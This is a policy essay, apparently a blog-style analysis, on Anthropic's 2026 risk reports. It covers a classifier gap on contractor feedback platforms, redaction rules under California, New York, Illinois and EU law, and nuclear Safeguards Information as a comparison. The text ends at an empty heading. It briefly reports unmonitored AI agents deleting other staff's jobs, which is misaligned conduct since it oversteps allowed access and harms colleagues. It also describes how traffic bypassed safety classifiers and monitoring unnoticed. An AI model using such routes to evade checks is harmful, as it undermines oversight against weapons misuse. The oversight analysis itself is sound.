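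Anthropic's reassurance rests partly on most of the conversations being short, because it assumes an attacker needs help over weeks or months. But the 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, or 133 million in total, and a contractor could have spread a long project over many short conversations. thezvi adds that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single conversation could help a great deal.

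### The February rating and the 2025 promises

The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026). The report covered the company's "activities as a whole", including models that it ran only internally. It reported a "very low but not negligible" risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use Anthropic's models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons.

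Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the protections behind this rating. The claim about vetting may have been accurate for customers with approved exemptions, but the contractors were in effect exempt too, and Anthropic had not vetted them.

Six months later, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, one step above very low. thezvi points out that these labels have no strict definitions, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk was slightly higher than it had stated or several times higher.

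If the rating also has to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet, the correction is consistent with the conclusion that the gap probably did no harm. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound, because a company that missed a gap of this size for 11 months can probably miss another.

The 2025 safeguards report also looks worse in hindsight. In it, Anthropic expected that periods of classifier failure would be rare, and promised to inventory its product surfaces, the routes by which people reach a model. Even a careful inventory might have left out the contractor platform, which is not a product in the usual sense. Anthropic also estimated that strong public jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in five. That estimate did not account for the contractors, who were a much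 smaller group than the general public but did not need a jailbreak at any point during the gap.

### A gap that was not in the full version either

A company can redact only what it knows. In the February report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* withholds the caveats on six of the company's ten main controls against model theft, without identifying which six. It also withholds the simplest ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, because the company wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data. A reader with the full version would learn about all of these weaknesses.

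The same reader would probably have missed the gap on the feedback platforms, because Anthropic had left those platforms out of its analysis. METR (2026) did not cover the section on biological weapons. If a qualified reviewer had read that section and applied METR's four tests to its redactions, every redaction could have passed, and the reviewer could have endorsed a rating that Anthropic later had to correct.

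Finding the gap required someone to examine the running system. The table compares several kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Would it probably have found the gap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full report | No | Anthropic had not considered the platforms |
| Searching the alerts | No | The flag had switched off the logging |
| Attacking Claude through a public account | No | The gap did not affect public traffic |
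| Asking staff whether the classifiers covered everything | Only if the question made someone check | Staff could have wrongly answered yes in good faith |
| Listing every user exempt from the classifiers | Yes, if staff built the list from the system's settings | About 50,000 people would have appeared on it |
| Comparing, for each source of traffic, the exchanges generated with the exchanges checked | Yes | The platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers checked none |
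| Sending a known dangerous question through every route | Yes | Nothing would have blocked it on a contractor's account |

The last inspection takes little effort. A tester with a contractor's account could have asked one question that the classifiers were known to block, and would have received an answer and found no alert. The outside experts who attack Anthropic's safeguards could not have done this. thezvi inferred from the August report that Britain's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. But someone trying to get past a classifier has little reason to ask whether it is running on traffic they never see.

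Staff could also have noticed that there were no alerts. Red-teamers were deliberately asking dangerous questions on these platforms, so months without an alert should have looked odd to anyone who knew about the red-teaming. There may have been nobody who knew about both the red-teaming and the missing alerts.

Other failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also escaped its routine checks. In August, it reported that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another case, AI agents were running unmonitored on computers with very sensitive resources, and staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter published by his office that Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.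 That review uncovered Anthropic's three break-ins. If a company's own checks rarely find failures like these, its statement that it knows of no others is weak evidence that there are none.

### The review by a Claude model

Anthropic printed an unusual review in the August report. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It described the section it had reviewed as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

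- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping data out of training, on which Anthropic relied, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that the model considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The company could have published an abstract version, the model wrote, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

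Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. It published the report with the incident still redacted.

The incident appears in the part of the report on misalignment, so it isn't evidence about protections against biological weapons, but it raises the same question about redaction. An abstract description might state what kind of control failed, how long the failure lasted and how staff found it, without naming the system. Anthropic published the first two of these for the feedback platforms, and could also explain the flag because it had already closed the gap. If the redacted weakness is still open, or if the details would reveal how to defeat the monitoring, Anthropic may have had a good reason to say less, but saying nothing about such an important incident would still be hard to justify.

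The model began its review by acknowledging a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what it could read. The reviewer's praise is therefore worth little. Its criticisms deserve more weight because they are awkward for Anthropic, but a few mild criticisms can make a favourable review look more independent than it is. Outsiders cannot check the finding about over-redaction without seeing the details of the incident.

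The public learned from the model's review that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic might not have volunteered this. The model's instructions were to compare the draft with what the company already knew, so they were less suited to finding a gap like the one on the feedback platforms. A model with access to the code could in principle trace which traffic bypasses the classifiers, but Anthropic would have to ask it to.

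An outside human reviewer could have done both jobs. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August report but did not. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

### How much credit the disclosure deserves

thezvi came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, on the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected the company to publish them. He worried about the fully redacted incident, and about Anthropic's description of the failures it listed as only a "representative sample". He also drew a practical lesson about the classifiers: if someone told him that they had got around them, he would now give a good chance that they had found a route the classifiers did not cover, with no need for a jailbreak. The security blogger found the risk ratings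 the least interesting part of the document and the accounts of incidents the most useful, since those make specific claims that someone could prove false.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. This could well work, since its own break-ins came to light soon after OpenAI's disclosure. But according to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the August report came out. The public could not tell from their silence whether they had checked and found nothing or had never checked.

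## What the law requires to be published, filed or kept

Anthropic probably had no duty under California law to disclose the 11-month gap in its classifiers. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But the failure of a misuse safeguard counts only if serious harm follows, and Anthropic found no evidence of such harm.

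New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws on what these developers must disclose, but none of the four requires a safeguard report by that name. The American laws cover a framework, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model, which can be part of a system card. The European rules rely more on a regulator reading the full version.

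| Law | What developers must publish | What they may remove | Must they mark and justify cuts? | Who can obtain the full version | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law protects | Yes, if they redact | Nobody, under the act itself | $1 million per violation |
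| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | Yes, if they redact | Nobody, unless the state adds a rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from 2027 | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | The same | Yes, if they redact | An independent auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No | The European Commission's AI Office | For false answers to the Commission, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

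### What California's SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer applies safeguards and uses outsiders to test them. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

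A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon qualifies. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so one in which a criminal directs the model step by step may fall outside the definition. A developer could then omit its safeguards against that kind of misuse from the required summaries.

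A developer may redact a required document if redaction is "necessary" on one of the grounds in the table. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

SB 53's rules on redaction are stricter than the approach in the notice at the front of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. One of Anthropic's reasons for removing material was that some analyses were preliminary, which is not a ground for redaction under SB 53. The notice also did not link reasons to particular cuts. The statute refers to the justification of "the redaction", which suggests that each redaction needs its own justification, though a court might accept a more general one. The sabotage report that METR reviewed in March 2026 came closer to this standard, with a footnote on each of its five redactions.

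The duty to explain applies only when a developer "redacts information in a document". It does not clearly cover summary, aggregation or unmarked omission, the other three ways of removing detail. Since the law requires only summaries of test results, a company can leave out a bad result without redacting anything. The duty also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so a separate, voluntary safeguard report might need no explanations.

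### False statements about risk

The main legal protection against a selective summary is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban is broader than the redaction rule because it also covers voluntary reports. It does not apply to statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

This test could be difficult to apply to Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic later raised the rating one step, from "very low" to "low", because it had overlooked the contractors' traffic. The state would first have to show that the original rating was materially false, which would be hard because neither term has a strict definition. An honest oversight satisfies the first half of the exemption, but a court would also have to decide whether it was reasonable to miss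 a route open to about 50,000 people.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only a large developer can incur it. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks its own framework or publishes a non-compliant document, so the state could also penalise an unjustified redaction. The act does not specify whether ten unjustified redactions in one document would count as one violation or ten.

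### What Californian officials can see

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must restrict these filings to staff who need them, and nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. Lawmakers exempted the filings because they found that the filings could contain information that would threaten public safety.

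The filings are also summaries, and they don't have to cover safeguards on products the public uses. The contractors' traffic might have belonged in them, because under the act a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate it. But the act does not define internal use, and Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so it could not have reported it.

No clause entitles the state to the unredacted version of a published document. The Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit, and the five-year retention rule preserves the evidence. But he would first need a reason to suspect that the company had redacted something improperly, and the published version may not provide one.

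SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, and a redaction made without a permitted ground would be one. A safety researcher who knew that a passage marked "trade secret" contained only an embarrassing test result could report it, and the developer could not lawfully use a contract to stop them. The report would be exempt from public-records requests, so the public might learn about the problem only if the state acted on it.

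### New York removed the state's right to the full version

New York's lawmakers originally sought more access for the state than California's officials have. An early bill required developers to show the Attorney General their unredacted safety protocol on request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) still listed this access and an annual independent audit among the act's provisions.

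Neither provision is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text that takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version does not require third-party audits. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and that the bill's sponsors had wanted stronger rules. The amended act closely resembles California's law, with the same redaction clause and five-year retention period.

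New York's version could be stronger in practice for two reasons. First, a large developer that wants to file its internal-use summaries on its own schedule needs the agreement of the state's new AI oversight office, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. The current deadline is 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Second, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to request unredacted reports, but a developer could object that lawmakers deliberately removed that access from the act.

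The office would need experts to make use of such reports. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. A research centre at Binghamton University will help by reviewing the safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

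New York may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Smaller states could then read filings they lack the staff to collect themselves. They would not get the full version of a safeguard report, because New York does not receive it.

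A drafting error could make the confidentiality of these summaries open to challenge. Section 1422 of the act requires them to be filed, but the public-records exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, which contains no such requirement. Lawmakers clearly meant to protect the filings, and a court would probably read the exemption that way, but someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

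### Illinois gives an auditor both versions

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) presents it as a step from transparency to verification. The law takes effect in 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

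Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, public reports, false statements and redactions, so the audit should cover whether each redaction was necessary and accurately justified. METR voluntarily checked Anthropic's redactions and found that a passage labelled as intellectual property contained none. From 2028, Illinois will require this check every year for every large developer the law covers.

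However, an audit of compliance is narrower than an audit of safety. If a company's framework promises to test its classifiers and report the results, the auditor can check that it did so. But the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a classifier that misses 6% of dangerous questions is good enough, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with a weak framework.

The act also sets conditions for the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would stop Faculty, which Accenture owns, from auditing Anthropic.

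Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material departures from the rules;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
- who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
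- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor read.

The lead auditor signs the audit report, but the developer redacts it. The developer could therefore redact the auditor's view that an earlier redaction was unjustified, although it would have to explain the new redaction and have a lawful ground for it. The auditor may be unable to object publicly, because the act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and gives the auditor no right to comment on the redactions. METR negotiated that right in its 2026 agreement with Anthropic.

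Officials receive the same redacted copy as the public. If they request access to the report, the act still provides it "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected that officials might obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

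### The European Union gives a regulator the full report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to test their models and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's chapter on safety and security applies to only a small number of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta declined to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

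One chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a provider to write a model report before it puts a model on the European market. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the tests, the safeguards and their limitations. It must also include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test, so the regulator can see some of the raw material behind a score. In content, the model report is the closest legal equivalent of a full safeguard report.

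The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider may redact it only where national security law requires. The provider must update the report if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. A provider that discovered a large gap in its classifiers might therefore have to tell the AI Office even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic concluded that its own gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk, so it could have argued that no update was necessary.

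A provider has to publish only a summarised version, and only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the provider may remove anything that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to mark or explain the cuts.

Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what officials can do with the full report. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and public security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. An exception applies when EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, for example when somebody reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

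A journalist could request a model report under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission could refuse if releasing it would harm commercial interests or public security. A strong public interest can override the commercial objection but not the security one, so it is important that the Commission does not treat a whole report as dangerous because of a few sentences.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

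Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand the documents that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. When it makes a request, it must state the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office can hold informal talks with the provider first, and an independent scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request.

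If the documents are not enough, the Commission can examine the model itself through an API, the source code or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to help. It could therefore test a classifier with its own dangerous questions. If it finds a serious risk, it can require better safeguards or have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

Providers who give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request face the fine in the table. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A true answer that leaves out the worst result counts as incomplete. Unlike California's law, the provision for this fine does not specifically cover misleading statements to the public. A provider could still be in trouble if its public claim contradicted what it had told the AI Office.

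### One miss rate under both sets of rules

Suppose the full version of a safeguard report contains the invented finding from the first section, with the weak step named: "The classifier missed 30 of 500 dangerous questions, including 22 of 40 about growing the virus."

In California, the developer has to publish a summary of its results. It could write that the classifier blocked 94% of dangerous questions. That statement would be true, and because the developer redacted nothing, it would not have to explain what it left out. The Attorney General could argue that the average is misleading because the classifier blocked only 45% of questions about a step that an attacker might need. But he would first have to learn about the 45% figure, which no clause requires the developer to send him.

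A more open developer might publish the whole sentence with the name of the step blacked out. It would have to add a note, such as "name of a laboratory step, removed for public safety", and keep the original for five years. If it also blacked out the numbers, it would need a ground for that, and public safety would be a weak one. It could avoid these requirements by leaving the sentence out of its summary. The law therefore imposes more requirements on a developer that marks its cuts than on one that writes a vaguer summary.

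In the EU, the provider should give the AI Office the entire sentence and at least five of the test's questions with their answers. Officials could ask for all 40 questions on the weak step, demand the results of a second test, or try the questions themselves. If the provider answered a formal request with only the 94% average, it could face a fine for giving incomplete information.

European readers might see only that the classifier "blocks the great majority of dangerous requests", with no sign that a number is missing. The Commission might find the weak step unacceptable and persuade the provider to repair it, which would make readers safer without their knowing. If it examined the sentence and did nothing, readers could not judge whether that was right. Officials could publish an overall verdict without revealing the step, but the Code does not require one for each report.

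### Arguments about the trade-secret exception

All three American laws allow trade-secret redactions without weighing the company's interest against the public's. The Seoul commitments required that comparison for commercial information. The statutes are stricter in requiring that a redaction be necessary, but a necessary redaction is allowed even if the missing information would reverse a reader's conclusion about the risk.

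SB 53 does not define "trade secret". California's general law defines the term as information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A method of training classifiers could easily qualify, but a miss rate is more doubtful because a rival could not build anything with it.

Companies mainly fear that disclosure would help their competitors, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued in defence of the redactions in METR's study of automated research. Supporters of stronger rules can accept this and still want officials to have the full text. The early New York bill allowed redactions in the public copy but gave the Attorney General the original. In California, groups that wanted more disclosure still supported SB 53, which contains the exception. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security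 California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

The commercial argument is much weaker when the reader is a regulator or auditor who must keep the information confidential. Some risk remains, because officials can leak documents and auditors can move to a competitor. Illinois reduces this risk by letting companies control how auditors read the material, but Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that some industry groups still object to audits. Another bill, S. 10373 in the New York State Senate, would have the state accredit outside verifiers and decide how much access they need. The state, rather than the company being checked, would also decide which redactions the company may make in the verifiers' summaries.

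No fine or court ruling over a redaction seems to have become public under any of these laws by December 2026. This is weak evidence that companies redact properly. The rules in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. California's Attorney General has no routine access to the text he would need to bring a case. The AI Act does not require the Commission to announce each request for information, so a dispute over a model report could already be under way without outsiders knowing.

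## Safeguards Information in nuclear power

American officials can read a nuclear power plant's whole security plan, but California and New York do not provide for the same access to an AI safeguard report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, approves each plan, inspects the plant and tests its guards. The plan is Safeguards Information, a legal category of unclassified material that only authorised people may read. The public gets a general description of the attack a plant must withstand and some totals from the tests.

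### What the law protects

Congress created the category in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a plant's detailed security measures. The prohibition applies only if disclosure is reasonably likely to do significant harm to public safety or national security "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The section does not protect information for its commercial value, although other laws protect trade secrets.

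Section 147 also requires the commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed. When the commission makes a new secrecy rule, it must explain to Congress why that rule goes no further than necessary. It can't use the section to withhold anything from the responsible congressional committees. Courts can review its decisions under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a judge read a disputed document in private.

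The detailed rules are in Part 73 of the commission's regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what is protected, including security plans, patrol schedules, passwords, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Alarm layouts and site drawings are protected only if the public can't easily work out what they show, so a fence visible from the road doesn't qualify.

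Some of the protection is temporary. Shipment schedules cease to be Safeguards Information 10 days after the last shipment in a series. Inspection reports are protected where they reveal a weakness that the plant has not yet corrected. After the correction, officials may release the information, but they first consider whether doing so would endanger other plants with similar systems. A jailbreak that one company has fixed might still work against another company's classifier, so disclosing it raises the same question.

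### Who may read it, and the penalties for disclosure

A reader must have a "need to know", which usually means their job requires the information. They must also pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check of their trustworthiness. Congress extended the fingerprinting requirement in 2005, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this into account when it rewrote the rules in 2008. Some officials, including members of Congress, are exempt from the checks but not from the need to know.

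The first page of a protected document must name the official who decided that it contains Safeguards Information, and give the date. An authorised reader who thinks the decision was wrong therefore knows whom to ask.

The penalties apply to anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not they hold a nuclear licence. The Atomic Energy Act sets a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each day a violation continues, and the commission raises the figure for inflation. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

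### A public description of the attacker and a protected one

The attack that a plant must be able to defeat is called the design basis threat. Section 73.1 of the public regulations describes it in general terms. The details are in the adversary characteristics document, which is Safeguards Information. The commission divides other security information in a similar way.

| Subject | What the public can read | What only authorised readers see |
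|---|---|---|
| The attackers | They are well trained, willing to die, able to attack from several directions, and may have help from an insider | How many there are and their detailed capabilities |
| Their weapons | Automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs on land or water, cyberattacks | Specific weapons and the size of the bombs |
| The defenders | At least ten armed responders, under the rules in force in mid-2026 | The actual number at each plant, their weapons and arrival times |
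| Weaknesses that inspectors find | How many there are, and a broad rating of how serious | What each weakness is |
| Mock attacks | National totals for each outcome | Which plants failed, and how |

Anthropic's threat model is less public than the nuclear one, because the company's 2025 safeguards report only summarises it. A description that followed the nuclear example might also give the number of people involved, their laboratory equipment and how many accounts they control, while keeping the likely routes to a weapon secret.

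A developer could follow this model only up to a point. Most people already assume that someone attacking a reactor would bring guns and explosives, so the commission reveals little by confirming it. A developer that named a pathogen, however, could narrow an attacker's search.

A more important difference is who writes the description. The commission sets one threat for all power reactors, so a plant's owner can't assume a weaker attacker to save money on guards. The commission also normally has to invite public comments before it changes the public half. Anthropic writes its own threat model, and can change the withheld parts without the public knowing.

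### Inspectors and mock attacks

The commission stations resident inspectors at operating plants and sends specialists to examine subjects such as cybersecurity and access control. The hardest test is a force-on-force inspection, in which a mock enemy attacks the plant. As of 2025, each plant was due for one every three years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these inspections worked that year. Inspectors first toured the site, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. With help from active members of the military's special operations forces, they then designed attacks aimed at possible weaknesses. The mock attackers tried to reach enough equipment to cause severe damage to the reactor core or the used fuel. Electronic equipment simulated gunfire, and a second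 shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

Such an exercise comes much closer to testing the whole system than a document review does. It could reveal that a plan depends on guards reaching a doorway faster than they can. But the guards know the exercise is coming, so it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary night.

In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers for the exercises, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, questioned whether such a force was independent. In 2005 Congress told the commission to reduce conflicts of interest in the exercises.

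### What the public learns about the results

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission published security findings for individual plants. It took its entire website offline that October and restored it in stages. In August 2004 it announced that it would stop publishing security findings and stop updating the security ratings on its website. It relaxed this policy in 2006 and has since disclosed whether a plant's findings were "Green", meaning very low significance, or worse. It still withholds the details of the worse findings.

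Congress also gets an annual report, with a public part and a protected part. The law calls for a classified version too, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress it had nothing classified to report for 2025. The details of each finding are in a separate enclosure that is unclassified but not public.

The public part covers 162 inspections in 2025, which produced 64 findings. Two findings were serious enough for stronger enforcement action, and 41 came from cybersecurity inspections at power plants. The year's 18 force-on-force inspections should have included 36 exercises, but bad weather and a government shutdown cancelled three. Of the other 33, the commission rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards stop the attackers from completing the sabotage but lose some of the vital equipment first.

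AI developers often leave out failure counts like these. The commission designs the exercises to exploit weaknesses, so two ineffective exercises out of 33 don't mean that a real attack would succeed 6% of the time.

From 2018 to 2025 the commission rated eight exercises ineffective, and all eight led to Green findings. A plant that failed to carry out its protective strategy can therefore have the same public rating as one with a minor lapse in record-keeping, and nearby residents may not be able to tell which problem their plant had.

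The total number of findings can also mislead. It fell by 48% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%, from 180. (Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) reports 184 inspections in 2023.) The commission attributes much of the fall in findings to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment, but also to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed badly. The public totals don't show whether plants improved or inspectors missed more.

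### How the commission chose the attacker

In April 2003 the commission ordered plants to defend against a stronger attacker than before. GAO investigated how the commission had decided on the details, and in March 2006 it reported that the staff's method was generally logical and that plants had substantially improved their security.

GAO criticized the industry's role in the process. The staff who assessed the threat had also collected the industry's comments on their draft. The industry objected to some of the proposals, including certain weapons, and the staff then changed some of them. Officials told GAO that they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process still made the standard appear to reflect what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than what terrorists might do. It recommended that different staff collect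 the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force should have to defeat.

An outsider with only the public description could not have made this criticism, because the disputed details were in the protected part. GAO could publish the criticism without naming the weapons. GAO did not determine whether the final threat was strong enough, so residents near a plant still had to trust the commission on that.

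### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the commission to report that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The commission passed the allegation to Exelon, the plant's owner. Exelon looked into it and found no evidence, and the commission closed the case that August.

Meanwhile a guard named Kerry Beal had filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. He took the video to a New York television station, WCBS, which alerted the commission in September. Inspectors went to the plant and confirmed the problem. Exelon replaced Wackenhut with its own guards, and in 2009 the commission proposed a fine of $65,000.

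Peach Bottom had resident inspectors, an approved security plan and a channel for complaints, so a lack of people with access did not cause the failure. The commission received the right information but relied on the company to check it. It later revised its guidance on when to refer allegations to a plant's owner.

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to learn that guards were sleeping. An official report that described a sleeping guard before the owner had corrected the problem might well have counted as Safeguards Information, even though a sleeping guard is not a technical secret. Outsiders found out because an employee took evidence to a journalist. Fear of the penalties for disclosing Safeguards Information could discourage another guard from doing the same, even if the evidence contained no such information.

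### What challengers could and could not contest in court

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group near the Diablo Canyon plant in California, opposed a plan to store used fuel there in dry casks. It wanted the commission to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the environment. The commission refused, arguing among other things that a public environmental review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters.

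In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that security concerns might limit what the commission published but did not excuse it from doing the analysis. A different appeals court sided with the commission in 2009, in a case about a New Jersey plant, so the 2006 ruling did not apply nationwide.

The commission then studied an attack on the Diablo Canyon casks, concluded that it would have no significant effect on the environment, and withheld much of the supporting material. Mothers for Peace, which had won the right to have the analysis done, asked for a closed hearing where it could challenge that material. The commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal.

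The advocacy group Public Citizen brought the other main case with Mothers for Peace and New York State. They challenged a 2007 rule that updated the public description of the design basis threat. They objected that the rule did not require plants to defend against attacks by aircraft. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2009, accepting the commission's reasoning that other parts of the government were responsible for stopping such attacks and that plants already had to prepare for large fires and explosions.

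Public Citizen lost, but it could see that the description left out aircraft and make the commission defend the omission. It could not have argued in the same way that the number of attackers was two or three too low, because that number was protected.

Someone who challenges a plant's licence can sometimes gain access to Safeguards Information. In a licensing case, a need to know means the person needs the information to argue a specific point and has the expertise to use it. A small group may therefore have to hire an expert before it can read the information. The organisation that produced the document first decides whether the person has a need to know, or the commission's staff do if they also hold a copy. If the challenger disputes the answer, the official presiding over the case decides.

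New procedures may make this harder, because someone who doesn't know that a protected analysis exists is unlikely to ask for it. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that a November 2026 rule abolishes the file of documents that the commission's staff used to disclose in contested licensing cases. The rule also excuses other participants from disclosing non-public drafts and some internal communications. It applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026.

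### The changes of 2026

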